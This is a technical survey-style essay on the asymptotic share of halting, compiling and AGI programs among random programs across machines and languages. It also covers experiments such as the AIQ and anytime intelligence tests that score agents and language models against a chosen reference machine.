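*The halting problem is decidable on a set of asymptotic probability one* (Hamkins and Miasnikov, 2013) considers Turing machines whose tape has a left end but no right end. A program is a table that gives a symbol to write, a next state, and a move of one cell left or right for each state and each symbol under the head. With $n$ states and a separate halting state, there are $(4(n+1))^{2n}$ tables. A machine that tries to move left from the leftmost cell falls off the tape, which ends its computation. Hamkins and Miasnikov prove that the share of machines that fall off before halting or repeating a state tends to 1 as $n$ grows.

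In a random table with many states, the first steps nearly always lead to states the machine hasn't visited yet. The table's entries for a new state are independent of the earlier steps, so the head is equally likely to move left or right, as in a random walk. George Pólya proved in 1921 that such a walk eventually falls off the left end of the tape with probability 1. Half of the walks that start on the leftmost cell fall off at the first step, about 92% within 100 steps and about 99.2% within 10,000.

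The share approaches 1 slowly, because a random machine with $n$ states first repeats a state after roughly $\sqrt n$ steps and then stops behaving like a random walk. By a rough estimate, a quarter of machines with 100 states repeat a state before they fall off, and it takes about 100 million states to bring this down to 1%.

The share of AGI programs on these machines tends to zero, because an agent that needs more than a few steps of computation can't be one of the machines that fall off almost at once. The share of programs that add two long numbers tends to zero for the same reason. The share of halting programs tends to 1 if falling off counts as halting, and to zero if it doesn't.

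The proof fails if the tape is infinite in both directions, an equally common design. Hamkins and Miasnikov find this unsatisfactory, and Bienvenu and colleagues described the two-way case as still open in 2016. A weaker result holds for every kind of tape. A machine can't halt if its table doesn't contain the halting state, and the share of such tables is $(n/(n+1))^{2n}$, which tends to $1/e^2$, or about 13.5%, as $n$ grows.

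Padding doesn't give a program a constant share here either. A larger machine can contain a five-state machine and never reach its own other states, but ten entries of its table must match exactly. Each entry specifies the next state, so its number of possible values, $4(n+1)$, grows with the number of states $n$. The share of tables that contain the five-state machine in a given position is therefore about $10^{-26}$ with 100 states and $10^{-36}$ with 1,000.

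### Halting and padding in C++

Valmari (2013), in *Asymptotic Proportion of Hard Instances of the Halting Problem*, describes cases like the one-way tape as "an anomaly stealing the result", because the theorem is true for a reason that has little to do with the question. He illustrates this with an invented language, SpaciousC++, which runs a file as C++ if the first half consists of spaces and otherwise halts immediately. SpaciousC++ can express everything that C++ can, but almost all its programs halt simply because their first half contains something other than spaces.

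For any complete C++ program, there is a character that, when added at the end, makes the program invalid no matter what follows. Valmari uses this to prove that the share of valid programs among all strings tends to zero. The same proof works for Brainfuck, where the character is an unmatched closing bracket.

Another anomaly is that the share of C++ programs without comments tends to zero as programs get longer. Valmari proves this using the extra freedom that comments allow. Outside comments, at least one of the 256 possible bytes is forbidden at every point in a file, so there are at most $255^n$ programs of $n$ bytes without comments. Inside a comment, nearly anything can appear, and a programmer can close a comment and immediately open another. His bound on the share is useful only for enormous files, because it doesn't drop below 1 until the programs are about 1.8 terabytes long, but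 the true share may fall sooner.

Valmari also asks whether each C++ program's behaviour keeps a constant share of all valid programs as length grows, and he could not find out. One might expect to get enough copies by adding an unused string of text to a program. If the string has $k$ characters and no escape codes (the special codes for characters such as quotation marks), there are $253^k$ ways to fill it. But one can also use the same space for two strings. The second string takes six characters of overhead, and there are $k-5$ ways to divide the remaining characters between the two, which gives $(k-5)\cdot 253^{k-6}$ programs. The ratio of one-string to two-string versions is

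$$\frac{253^k}{(k-5)\cdot 253^{k-6}} = \frac{253^6}{k-5},$$

which tends to zero. Three strings eventually beat two in the same way, so the copies made with a single string become a vanishing share. Valmari presents this as evidence and not as a proof, since escape codes make the exact count too difficult and some other kind of padding might do better. The lengths involved are again far beyond any real program. Two strings overtake one only when $k$ exceeds $253^6$, or about 260 trillion characters.

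Valmari does get a positive constant by moving the free data out of the program and into an input file, where every byte is allowed. Suppose a tester looks at pairs of a comment-free C++ program and an input file, answers "halts", "doesn't halt" or "I don't know", and is never wrong. Valmari proves that the share of pairs that halt but get the answer "I don't know" stays above a positive constant.

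The proof uses a program that reads its input file as a number $x$, a guess at how many halting pairs the tester misses among those of the same total size as the program and its input. The program adds $x$ to the number of pairs of that size that the tester recognises as halting, then simulates all pairs of that size until that many have halted. One of these pairs is the program with its own input, and it can't finish simulating itself before it has finished. The guess is therefore wrong for every possible input file, so the true number must be too large for the file to hold.

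If the program takes 1,000 bytes, this gives a share of at least $256^{-1{,}001}$, or about $10^{-2{,}411}$. Like the floor from the padding argument, this is a positive constant too small to distinguish from zero by sampling. Valmari also proves that the share of pairs that halt does not converge to a limit, which is also true on optimal machines.

### Random lambda terms and random combinators

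The lambda calculus, the basis of Tromp's binary language, builds programs (called terms) from functions, applications and variables. Evaluating a term may never end. A term is strongly normalising if evaluating it always ends, whatever the order of evaluation.

David, Grygiel and colleagues (2009), in *Asymptotically almost all λ-terms are strongly normalizing*, measure a term's size by the number of functions and applications in it. They count only terms in which every variable belongs to a function. As the size $n$ grows, the share of these terms that are strongly normalising tends to 1. Variables add nothing to the size, so putting another function at the front of a term adds only one to its size but gives every variable inside it one more function to refer to. Almost all large terms begin with many nested functions, and almost none have more than two functions in use side by side. Evaluation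 of terms with this shape nearly always terminates.

Combinatory logic can compute the same functions without variables. Its programs are built from S and K, which Obermeyer also uses, and I, which returns its input. David and colleagues prove the opposite result for combinatory logic, that the share of strongly normalising programs tends to 0. This is because almost every large combinator contains any given small one, including $SII(SII)$, which turns back into itself when evaluated and so never finishes. Their formula implies that about half of all combinators with around 500,000 applications contain $SII(SII)$.

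By the same theorem, almost every sufficiently large combinator contains any given AGI program. For an AGI program with 1,000 applications, "sufficiently large" means about $10^{1{,}080}$ applications. But a combinator that contains the program may never run it, because K discards its second input. In the lambda calculus, with size measured as above, almost no large term contains any given AGI program, if that program is a term without undefined variables.

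David and colleagues explain the reversal by how translation changes a program's size. The usual translation from combinators to lambda terms increases size by at most a constant factor, but it produces only a vanishing share of all lambda terms. Translating a lambda term of size $n$ into a combinator can give a size of around $3^n$, because it takes many combinators to keep track of what a variable would refer to. Such a complete reversal can't happen between two effectively optimal machines, because translating between them adds only a constant number of bits.

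The result can also reverse within the same language if size is measured differently. In *A natural counting of lambda terms*, Bendkowski, Grygiel and colleagues (2015) write each variable as a number showing how many functions out it refers, and they count that number toward the term's size. References to more distant functions then add more to the size, and the share of strongly normalising terms tends to 0. Their count includes terms with undefined variables. Their measure of size is closer to that of binary lambda calculus, where a variable also takes more bits the further out it refers.

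*Combinatorics of λ-terms* (2016) uses the same kind of measure and finds that, as with combinators, almost every large term contains any given part. It also finds that almost no large term is typeable, so a simple type checker would reject nearly all of them.

### How many programs compile

Many compilers for everyday languages also check types. Szabó, Winterer and Su (2024), in *Compilation Quotient (CQ)*, measured how often twelve compilers accept random programs. They generated the programs from each language's grammar, so every program had correct syntax and the compilers rejected programs only for other errors, such as using a variable that doesn't exist or dividing text by a number.

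They limited each program to two variable names, roughly one constant per data type and a single main function, and excluded the standard library. They divided program sizes up to 256 bytes into 16 equal intervals and aimed for 100,000 programs in each, or 10,000 for Java and Kotlin, whose compilers were slow. They sampled more than 12 million programs. The compilation quotient is the percentage of programs that the compiler accepts.

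| Language | Compilation quotient | Language | Compilation quotient |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | 48.11 | Haskell | 0.128 |
| Erlang | 6.51 | Fortran | 0.033 |
| C# | 1.69 | COBOL | 0.032 |
| C++ | 0.598 | Go | 0.030 |
| Kotlin | 0.308 | Swift | 0.018 |
| Java | 0.265 | Rust | 0.0004 |

Six of 1.5 million Rust programs compiled. C's score is about 120,000 times Rust's and 80 times C++'s, although C++ includes almost all of C.

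These figures give short programs far more weight than program density does, because the sample has about as many programs under 16 bytes as between 240 and 256 bytes, even though vastly more programs exist in the longer range. In every language except C and Erlang, the acceptance rate is close to zero well before 256 bytes. In Erlang it reaches zero at about 253 bytes. In C it varies between about 25% and 50% and shows no sign of dropping to zero even at 1,000 bytes.

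Most of the long C programs only declare a pointer, which is a variable that holds a memory address. C allows pointers to pointers to pointers, and adding another level puts no new condition on the rest of the declaration. One valid program in the sample uses 780 bytes for such a declaration. When Szabó and colleagues removed pointer declarations from the grammar, the acceptance rate fell to zero at around 950 bytes. Without any declarations, it fell to zero quickly.

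C++ allows the same pointer declarations, but they make up a smaller part of its long programs. Its grammar can also produce long chains of names such as `var2::var1::var1`, which are valid only if the program contains matching definitions, and random programs hardly ever do. In Rust, most long programs are arithmetic expressions. Each operator requires compatible types on both sides, so longer expressions are less likely to be valid.

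A program can compile without doing anything sensible. One accepted Haskell program defines a value as minus itself and runs forever. Erlang ranks second because its compiler doesn't check types in advance, so it accepts many programs that crash as soon as they run. Many of the extra programs that a stricter compiler rejects would have failed anyway, so Rust's low score is no reason to think that working programs are rarer in Rust than in Erlang.

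### What small programs print

Researchers can run every program for very small machines. In *Calculating Kolmogorov Complexity from the Output Frequency Distributions of Small Turing Machines*, Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues (2012) did this for all $22^{10}$ (about 27 trillion) Turing machines with five states, two symbols and a tape that is infinite in both directions. Each machine starts on a blank tape, and if it halts, its output is the string on the cells it has visited.

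Mirror-image machines print mirror-image strings, so running 4 in every 11 machines was enough to infer what all of them do. The program also skipped machines that obviously never halt, such as those whose tables don't include the halting state. The run took 18 days on 25 processors.

Soler-Toscano and colleagues stopped each machine after 500 steps. One five-state machine halts only after 47,176,870 steps, but very few halt after step 500. In a sample of about 12 billion machines run for up to 5,000 steps, only 50 did.

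The machines printed 99,608 different strings, including every string of up to 11 bits and all but two of the 12-bit strings. Each string's complexity can be estimated from its frequency using the coding theorem. The most frequent seven-bit strings are 0000000 and 1111111, followed by 1111110 and its variants. Strings with no obvious pattern, like 0001011, are the least frequent.

Soler-Toscano and colleagues checked whether the ranking is stable by comparing it with the ranking from four-state machines, which had printed 1,832 strings. For strings of three to eight bits, the frequencies from the smaller machines account for 99.23% of the variation in the frequencies from the larger machines. Across all 1,832 strings, the two rankings have a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean identical order, but 20 strings differ by at least 600 places.

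This compares two sizes of the same kind of machine. Delahaye and Zenil hoped that different natural programming languages would agree on which of two strings is simpler, and testing that requires ranking the strings in a different kind of language.

Lemus, Acuña and colleagues (2021), in *Computable Model Discovery and High-Level-Programming Approximations to Algorithmic Complexity*, ran all the short programs in IMP, a small textbook language with assignments, arithmetic, if-statements and while-loops. They measured length by the number of parts in a program, counting each digit as one part. There are 123,089,621 programs of length 9 or less. Each program stores numbers in registers, and its output is these numbers converted to bits and joined together.

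They first drew a random sample of about 13.8 million programs that halt, allowing each up to 10,000 steps. None took more than 9 steps, and when they later ran all the programs, the longest halting run also took 9 steps. The share that halts falls from 99.0% at length 4 to 94.1% at length 9. By contrast, the counts in Soler-Toscano and colleagues' paper imply that only about 27% of four-state Turing machines halt. A random transition table often sends a Turing machine into an endless loop, while an IMP program can run forever only if it contains a while-loop whose condition stays true.

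The full run produced about a million different strings. For each one, the first shortest program that Lemus and colleagues found just stores the corresponding number in a register, so IMP ranks short strings by how many digits their numbers have. The seven-bit strings correspond to the numbers 127 to 254, which all have three digits, so all 128 strings get the same complexity in IMP. The five-state Turing machines divide the same strings into 31 levels.

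The two rankings therefore hardly agree for strings of this length, at least when the IMP ranking is based on the shortest program for each string. A ranking by how often IMP programs print each string might be closer to the Turing machines' ranking, but Lemus and colleagues don't compare the two. Longer IMP programs would also start to use patterns. Lemus and colleagues give an example of length 25 that computes $8^8$ and prints a string of 27 bits. Each extra unit of length multiplies the number of IMP programs by about 14, so there are more than $10^{26}$ programs of length 25, too many to run.

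Even perfect agreement between languages on short strings would be weak evidence about long programs. The rarest string that the five-state machines print has a probability of about one in a billion, so all their complexity estimates lie within about 30 bits of one another. Interpreters between small languages usually take hundreds of bits, so the invariance theorem would allow another language to rank these strings in any order. If several unrelated languages ranked them alike, it would suggest that small languages are all biased toward repetition and symmetry, but it wouldn't show that their complexity estimates for a 10,000-bit agent agree to within a few bits.

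### Programs that do something useful

William Langdon, who studies methods for evolving programs, asked how often random programs compute a given function. In work published from 2002 onwards, he modelled a program without loops as a list of instructions that change a fixed amount of memory. When the instructions are random, the contents of the memory form a Markov chain, in which each new state depends only on the previous state and the next instruction. Under mild conditions, the probabilities of the states converge as programs get longer, so the share of programs that compute each function approaches a limit.

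A one-bit memory with four equally likely instructions shows what the limit can look like. The instructions set the bit to 0, set it to 1, flip it, or do nothing. Once a program has set the bit, the input is lost. The share of $n$-instruction programs that return their input unchanged is $2^{-(n+1)}$, or one in 2,048 for $n = 10$. As $n$ grows, the share that always return 0 and the share that always return 1 each approach one half. If the language has only the flip and do-nothing instructions, which never destroy information, half of the programs of every length return their input and the other half flip it.

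Langdon found the same contrast on larger models. On ordinary computers, where instructions overwrite data, most long random programs ignore their input and compute a constant. This doesn't happen on computers where every instruction can be undone. An agent has to react to what it observes, so a language in which most long random programs ignore their input is a bad language to search for agents.

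His limits apply only to programs without loops. He and Riccardo Poli later studied a small computer with seven instructions, including jumps. On that computer, the share of programs that halt falls toward zero as program length increases.

The most complete count of a complicated behaviour comes from Avida, a simulated world in which programs compete by copying themselves. Each program is a list of instructions from a set of 26. Christoph Adami and colleagues reported in *Origin of life in a digital microcosm* (2017) that they had tested all $26^8$ (about 209 billion) programs of eight instructions, the shortest length at which any program can copy itself. They found 914 that do, or about one in 228 million.

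One particular program of eight instructions takes $8 \log_2 26$, or about 37.6 bits, to specify. If only one program of that length could copy itself, the share of self-replicators would be $2^{-37.6}$. There are 914, so the share is about $2^{-27.8}$, almost a thousand times as high. A lower bound that counts only the padded copies of a single AGI program could likewise be too low, because it leaves out other ways to write an AGI program of the same length.

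Self-replication is also easier in Avida than in most languages, because Avida has instructions for reserving memory, copying an instruction and splitting off the copy. Removing these instructions would make self-replicators longer and rarer, just as an AGI-poor language makes agents longer and rarer.

In *Computational Life* (2024), Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues started with a large pool of random programs, which in one setup held 131,072 programs of 64 bytes each. They repeatedly joined two programs, ran the result and separated them again. Programs could change themselves and each other while running, but the researchers did not reward any behaviour.

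In variants of Brainfuck that allow programs to copy themselves, such programs usually appeared after a while and took over the pool. They also arose in the language Forth and in the machine code of two early microprocessors. They did not arise in SUBLEQ, a language with a single instruction, although people can write them by hand. One possible reason is that the shortest known self-copying programs in SUBLEQ are much longer than those in the other languages.

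These experiments don't measure how rare self-replicators are among random programs, because the pool changes as they run. A fragment that copies even a little of itself becomes more common, which makes further improvements more likely. A process like this can find programs that random sampling would almost never find. It worked here because copying itself better directly makes a program more common. A program that is slightly better at planning gets no such advantage unless someone sets up the pool to favor planning.

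### From simple properties to agents

Some of these counts put an upper bound on the share of AGI programs. A program that doesn't compile can't be an agent, so at most 0.0004% of the programs in Szabó and colleagues' Rust sample could be agents. This bound is far too high to be informative, since it applies equally to programs that play noughts and crosses. Multiplying the shares for several properties doesn't give a tighter bound, because the properties are not independent. For example, a program that compiles is more likely than a random file to do something useful.

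Sampling can't measure very small shares. If a trillion random programs include no AGI program, the share is probably below about three in a trillion. Exhaustive counts have covered only tiny programs, such as five-state Turing machines, which take about 45 bits to specify. No program in these counts comes close to adapting to an unfamiliar environment. Studies of random and trained neural networks examine systems that are closer to agents, but in those studies the network's design takes the place of the programming language.

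Extending a trend to longer programs is risky as well. The acceptance rate for C rises and falls several times in the first few hundred bytes. $SII(SII)$ is extremely rare in combinators with 100 applications, but almost all combinators with 10 million applications contain it. Other trends are certain in the limit but appear only in programs too large to fit on a disk.

Extrapolation is sound in one kind of language, where the interpreter ignores everything after the end of the program. Valmari proves that for these languages, a finite table of answers for short programs settles whether programs halt, for all but a chosen share of programs at every length. This works because, as files get longer, a growing share of them consist of a short program followed by characters the interpreter ignores. The same argument applies to any property that depends only on the part that runs, including whether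 the program is an AGI.

However, the table would have to be large. By the padding argument, if the share of AGI programs is around $2^{-10{,}000}$, a table that omits even one program of 10,000 bits or less could miss as much as the entire share.

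## Experiments that score agents on sampled environments

Even a very short program can serve as a test environment, so random sampling is a practical way to generate environments, though it is hopeless for finding an AGI program. Since 2010, a few groups have used sampled or computer-generated tasks to turn complexity-based definitions of intelligence into tests that a computer can run. Their results are the main evidence on whether the choice of reference machine affects real agents' scores as much as the proofs allow.

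### The AIQ test

Legg and Veness (2011), in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, call their test the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient, or AIQ. They draw random programs $p_1, \ldots, p_N$, run the agent once in the environment that each program describes, and average the rewards:

$$\hat\Upsilon(\pi) = \frac1N \sum_{i=1}^{N} \hat V^{\pi}_{p_i}.$$

The formula has no weights because the sampling already weights each environment by its coin-flip probability, which includes all the environment's programs, not only the shortest. This avoids having to compute Kolmogorov complexities. An earlier test did compute them, and it took over two trillion program runs to find the complexity of a single 15-symbol program.

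The reference machine is a variant of Brainfuck (BF). In each round, the environment program reads the agent's latest and earlier actions from an input tape, then writes a reward and an observation to an output tape. In the standard setting, each tape cell holds one of five symbols, and rewards range from −100 to 100. The two-instruction program `,.` outputs an action as the reward, so the best policy is to always choose the highest-numbered action.

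Legg and Veness added an instruction that writes a random symbol, so environments can be unpredictable. The first bit of each program decides whether all its rewards change sign, so an agent that acts at random scores 0 on average. Alexander and Hutter later proposed the same symmetry as a general requirement for reference machines.

Some sampled programs are useless as environments. The test deletes code that has no effect, such as `+-`, and discards any program without both a read instruction and a write instruction. It also discards programs that take more than 1,000 steps in any round, though about 90% stay within that limit. These filters change the weight of every environment, so they are as much a part of the reference machine as the language is.

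To see what the test contains, Legg and Veness generated 200,000 programs that met these conditions. Almost 40% had 10 symbols or fewer, but a substantial share had 20 or more. Legg and Veness found that programs with fewer than five symbols made dull environments, and they could not understand many of the programs with 30.

Short programs take up a lot of the testing time and provide little information, so the test adapts its sampling. It groups programs by length and by the patterns of symbols they contain, estimates how much an agent's reward varies within each group, and draws more programs from the groups that contribute most to the uncertainty. It then weights each group's average by the group's true probability, so the expected score stays the same. For one agent, this halved the share of sampled programs with 10 symbols or fewer, to 20%, and shifted sampling toward programs of 20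 to 40 symbols.

The agents, from simplest to most complex, were:

- **Random**, which picks any action.
- **Freq**, which usually picks the action with the best average reward and ignores observations.
- **Q(0)**, or basic Q-learning, which keeps a table of how much reward to expect from each action after each observation.
- **Q(λ)**, which also gives earlier actions credit for a reward.
- **HLQ(λ)**, which adjusts its own learning rate.
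- **MC-AIXI**, an approximation of AIXI that predicts from a limited stretch of recent history and plans by simulating possible futures.

With episodes of 100,000 rounds, the scores rose in this order. Shorter episodes lowered the scores, and MC-AIXI no longer ranked first because it learns slowly, while the other agents kept their order. The ranking therefore depends on episode length, even on one machine.

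Legg and Veness then varied the machine by trying 2, 10 and 20 symbols, using more cells for observations, swapping the reward and the observation on the tape, and raising the step limit. They report that the results stayed qualitatively the same, although agents took longer to learn when there were more symbols. This supports what Legg and Hutter had reported for simple agents and natural machines.

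But every variant was still BF, and Legg and Veness acknowledge that they tried no other language. They take some hope from BF being the first machine they tried, which suggests that it isn't special. This is weak evidence, because even if only half of all simple machines ranked agents sensibly, the first one tried would have a 50% chance of doing so.

### Repeating and extending the test

Vadinský (2016), in *Towards an Artificially Intelligent System*, repeated the experiments with newly sampled programs. In the standard setting, the best scores of Freq and the three Q-learning agents were within 1.4 points of the originals at every episode length. MC-AIXI scored 3.5 points higher than before with the shortest episodes and 4.3 points lower with the longest, perhaps because the original report doesn't give the agent's exact settings. The agents ranked in the same order as before.

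Changing the number of symbols changed the agents' order, contrary to the original finding. As the number of possible actions grew from 2 to 20, every agent's score fell except Freq's, and MC-AIXI's fell most. Vadinský suggests that the agents' settings may have suited the five-symbol machine too closely. Adding observation cells made little difference to any agent except MC-AIXI.

An agent's score depends heavily on its settings. Vadinský ran 840 configurations of MC-AIXI on the standard machine with episodes of 100,000 rounds, and the average scores of different groups of configurations ranged from 26.8 to 51.9. Configurations that planned only one step ahead averaged 39.8, while those that planned two to five steps ahead averaged 49.5. He found larger differences between configurations than between agents, so anyone claiming that one agent outranks another has to state which configuration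 of each was tested.

He also found that in some environments, rewards depend only on chance, or a random symbol overwrites the agent's action before it can have any effect. These environments can't separate good agents from bad ones, so they only add noise to the score.

*Towards General Evaluation of Intelligent Systems* (Vadinský, 2018) concludes that the test seems reliable but is sensitive to its settings and depends on the reference machine. Later work has mostly tested more agents. *Towards Evaluating Policy Optimisation Agents Using Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient Test* (Vadinský and Zeman, 2024) tested two methods that train neural networks by trial and error, again using BF with five symbols. With enough training, both reached about the same maximum score as Q-learning, but they did much worse after short training. *Initial Evaluation of Deep Q-Learning in the Algorithmic Intelligence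 Quotient Test* (Vadinský and Dvorák, 2025) added a version of Q-learning that uses a neural network.

### The anytime intelligence test

*Measuring universal intelligence* (Hernández-Orallo and Dowe, 2010) presents a test designed for any system, whether animal, human or machine, regardless of its speed. An examiner can stop the test at any time and get a score, which becomes more accurate the longer the test runs. The test adjusts the difficulty of its environments to the examinee so that it doesn't spend most of its time on trivial ones. It also gives complex environments more weight than the Legg-Hutter score does.

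To measure difficulty, they use a quantity that Leonid Levin introduced, which adds the logarithm of a program's running time to its length:

$$Kt(x) = \min_{p\,:\,U(p)=x} \big\{\, |p| + \log_2 \text{time}(p) \,\big\}.$$

A 30-bit program that takes 1,024 steps gives a value of 40. Unlike Kolmogorov complexity, $Kt$ is computable, because a very slow program can't give a lower value than a short and fast one.

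The environments must respond immediately, give a random agent an average reward of 0, and never trap the agent in a state where its actions no longer matter. The last condition excludes the heaven-or-hell environments that Leike and Hutter used in their proofs. Excluding them reduces the damage that a bad choice of machine can do, but the machine still determines how complex each remaining environment is.

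Hernández-Orallo had already tried to limit this dependence in his 1998 C-test, which asks for the next letter in a series. For example, the series a, a, z, c, y, e, x alternates between a sequence that goes backwards through the alphabet and one that skips every other letter, so the answer is g. The C-test accepts a series only if no other pattern of similar complexity fits it. Hernández-Orallo and Dowe say that this minimises the problem of choosing a machine without completely solving it.

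The invariance theorem guarantees that the simplest pattern on one machine is also the simplest on another only if the complexities of the two simplest patterns differ by more than the combined length of the interpreters in both directions. The example series have complexities of only 9 to 14, so the theorem does not guarantee this for them.

### People and Q-learning on the same test

In the first version of the interactive test, the agent moves between cells connected by arrows. Two other characters, Good and Evil, move in a repeating pattern and leave positive and negative rewards in the cells they visit. *Evaluating a reinforcement learning algorithm with a general intelligence test* (Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and Hernández-Orallo, 2011) describes an example with eight cells and 10,000 steps. A random agent averaged 0, one that moved to Good whenever Good was next to it averaged just under 0.5,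 and Q-learning reached about 0.625. An agent that could foresee Good's next move reached about 0.83.

They then averaged results over hundreds of such environments and estimated each one's complexity by compressing its description. Q-learning earned clearly lower rewards in more complex environments, so the complexity estimate captures something that makes learning harder.

Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, gave the test to 20 students and staff of a university department. Each person played seven environments with three to nine cells, for 350 steps in total, and a Q-learning agent played the same ones. The screen used neutral symbols, so people had to find out which character was Good.

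People averaged 0.237 and Q-learning 0.259, a difference that was not statistically significant ($P = 0.506$). Yet Insa-Cabrera and colleagues don't consider Q-learning, an algorithm of a few lines, very intelligent. If AGI meant matching the average person on this test, that short program would qualify and AGI programs would be common in many languages.

The experiment favoured Q-learning in some ways. Insa-Cabrera and colleagues chose the algorithm's settings after trying 400 combinations on environments of this kind, while the people had no such preparation. Good and Evil repeated fixed sequences without reacting to anything, and the generator could not produce every computable environment. With only 20 participants, the experiment could also have missed a modest difference.

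Insa-Cabrera and colleagues think the main fault is the distribution of environments, because a universal prior gives most of its weight to simple patterns and almost none to environments with rich interaction. Legg and Veness offer a related explanation, that the test's random patterns are better suited to algorithms than to people. *Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011) describes a similar earlier result, in which simple programs written by Sanghi and Dowe in 2003 scored about as well as people on ordinary IQ tests.

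A follow-up proposed the "Darwin-Wallace distribution", which the project's website, anYnt's *Anytime Universal Intelligence*, describes as a more realistic prior for constructing tests. Switching to it amounts to choosing a different reference machine because the first gave an implausible result. The resulting test may well be better, but it can't be independent evidence that the score is objective.

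### Tests of language models

Recent complexity-based tests of language models use sequences instead of interactive environments. In *SuperARC*, Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues (2026) asked models to continue sequences and to write formulas or code that produce them. As the sequences became more complex, the models more often returned the sequence itself instead of a shorter rule. The models included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is several generations old.

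The test depends on a reference machine, although Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues present it as independent of human assumptions. This is because they estimate complexity from the outputs of very many small programs, as Soler-Toscano, Zenil and colleagues did with five-state Turing machines. The language IMP ranked short strings quite differently, so a version of the test based on it might treat other sequences as difficult.

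*Artificiality's First Exam* (Hernández-Orallo, 2026) uses language models as the reference machines. A program is a prompt in ordinary English, and its length in bits is $-\log_2$ of the probability the model assigns to it given the start of the sequence to be continued. The difficulty of an item is the length of the shortest prompt found that makes the model continue the sequence correctly, plus the logarithm of the number of tokens the model processes.

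One item lists the first letter of each chemical element's symbol: H, H, L, B, B, C, N. A rule that repeats the first six letters forever also fits those six, so the test has to show more letters. Gemini 3.6 Flash, one of the twelve models tested, also invented the items, searched for rival rules and checked the answers, which may have given it an advantage.

Three small language models served as reference machines, so this is the closest anyone has come to testing several machines with the same set of examinees. From 151 items, Qwen3-14B certified 51, Phi-4 certified 38 and Qwen3-8B certified 32. The fitted curves give the difficulty, in bits, at which each examinee's accuracy falls to two-thirds:

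| Examinee | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Phi-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 194 | 129 | 125 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 176 | 119 | 128 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 167 | 116 | 130 |
| GPT-5 nano | 127 | 88 | 82 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 89 | 59 | 71 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88 | 69 | 59 |

The number of bits depends heavily on the reference machine, but the order of the examinees changes little. The rankings of all twelve by this measure have correlations of between 0.95 and 0.99 for the three pairs of machines. GPT-5.6 Sol is the leading model when either of the two Qwen models is the reference machine, but Claude Fable 5.1 leads when Phi-4 is used.

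Some of this agreement was to be expected. The examinees answered one set of questions, and the reference machine only determined which items counted and how difficult each one was. The three machines also learned from similar human text, and two of the examinees were so weak that any reasonable test would put them last. With Qwen3-14B as the reference, examinees' scores correlated at 0.76 with an index that Epoch AI calculates from other benchmarks, which suggests that the test measures something real. But a series of letters or words can't test exploration, where a bad prior does the most harm.

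### How common bad machines are

The proofs construct machines on which a chosen agent wins or loses, so no number of sensible results on BF can refute them. But they don't show what share of simple machines behave this way. A deliberate trick that takes 50 extra bits to describe would appear in only about one in $2^{50}$ randomly written machines. Accidental biases, such as the effect of the number of actions on MC-AIXI's rank, could be far more common.

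The AIQ experiments also vary only the machine that generates the test. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic prior affects behavior through the agent's own beliefs, but MC-AIXI's beliefs come from its built-in predictor, not from BF programs. MC-AIXI's good scores are therefore no evidence about how an agent with a universal prior would behave on a badly chosen machine.

### An experiment with many machines

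A better experiment would score one set of agents on many independently designed machines. Thirty teams could each build a small universal language without seeing any agent's results. The languages should be of different kinds, such as tape machines, register machines, combinators and rewriting systems. A second group of machines could come from a random generator that adds instructions to a universal core, which keeps every machine universal. The first group would show how much scores vary among languages that people naturally choose. The second would show how often a simple machine gives misleading scores by accident.

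All machines would need the same numbers of actions, observations and rewards, because Vadinský's results show that the number of actions alone can change the agents' ranking. The researchers would also have to fix the agents' settings in advance, or tune them on machines left out of the comparison. Otherwise the experiment would partly measure which machine the agents were tuned for.

For each pair of machines, the researchers would compute the rank correlation

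$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)},$$

where $n$ is the number of agents and $d_i$ is the difference between agent $i$'s two ranks. With only six agents, as in the AIQ test, swapping two neighbours lowers the correlation to 0.94, so chance errors could look like real disagreement. With 20 agents, the same swap leaves it above 0.99.

Thirty machines give 435 pairs. Scoring the agents twice on each machine, with separate samples of environments, would show how much of the disagreement is sampling noise. With 10,000 environments of 100,000 rounds each, one agent needs a billion rounds per machine. That is practical for Q-learning but not for a large language model, so the slower agents would need shorter episodes and fewer environments.

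If the correlations between machines were nearly as high as those between two samples from the same machine, the choice among such machines would hardly matter for these agents. If none of 30 machines gave a clearly different ranking, the researchers could be 95% confident that fewer than about one in ten machines from the same source would do so. Lowering that limit to one in a hundred would take about 300 machines with the same result. If the correlations fell as interpreters grew longer, the results would show how similar two machines must be for their scores to agree.

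The thirty teams might still share habits that other designers lack, and the random generator has to be written in some language, so the result would apply only to machines from those sources. People should also take a shortened version of the test, because all the machines could produce the same ranking and still place Q-learning level with people.

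## Indirect evidence on how long the shortest AGI program is

In a language that ignores surplus bits, the share of AGI programs is at least about $2^{-L}$, where $L$ is the length of the shortest one. Unless the class of AGI programs is exotic, a much larger share would require a shorter program. Nobody knows $L$ for any ordinary language. The length of any working example is an upper bound on $L$, which gives a lower bound on the share. There is much less evidence that $L$ is large, and most arguments for it are about how hard an AGI program is to find.

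### AIXItl, a short program with an impossible running time

Without a time limit, $L$ is probably small, since the cut-down version of AIXI described earlier would take a few pages of code. Hutter's *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* describes a more refined agent, AIXItl, which competes with all agents whose programs have at most $l$ bits and use at most $t$ steps per action.

Each competing program outputs an action and an estimate of the reward it will earn. A bad program could give itself a huge estimate, so AIXItl admits only programs that provably never overestimate. It works as follows:

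1. Write out every string of $l_P$ bits and keep those that are valid proofs that some program never overestimates its reward.
2. Discard any of these programs that are longer than $l$ bits.
3. Before each action, run all the remaining programs for up to $t$ steps. A program that doesn't finish gets an estimate of 0.
4. Take the action proposed by the program with the highest estimate, observe the result, and return to step 3.

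Hutter proves that AIXItl's estimate is at least as high as that of any program that is within the limits and has a short enough proof. The length of AIXItl's code grows only with the logarithm of $l \cdot t \cdot l_P$, because the three limits are numbers written into the code. With $l$ at ten million, $t$ at $10^{15}$ and $l_P$ at a billion, the limits take about 103 bits. The rest of the code, which checks proofs and runs programs, has a fixed length.

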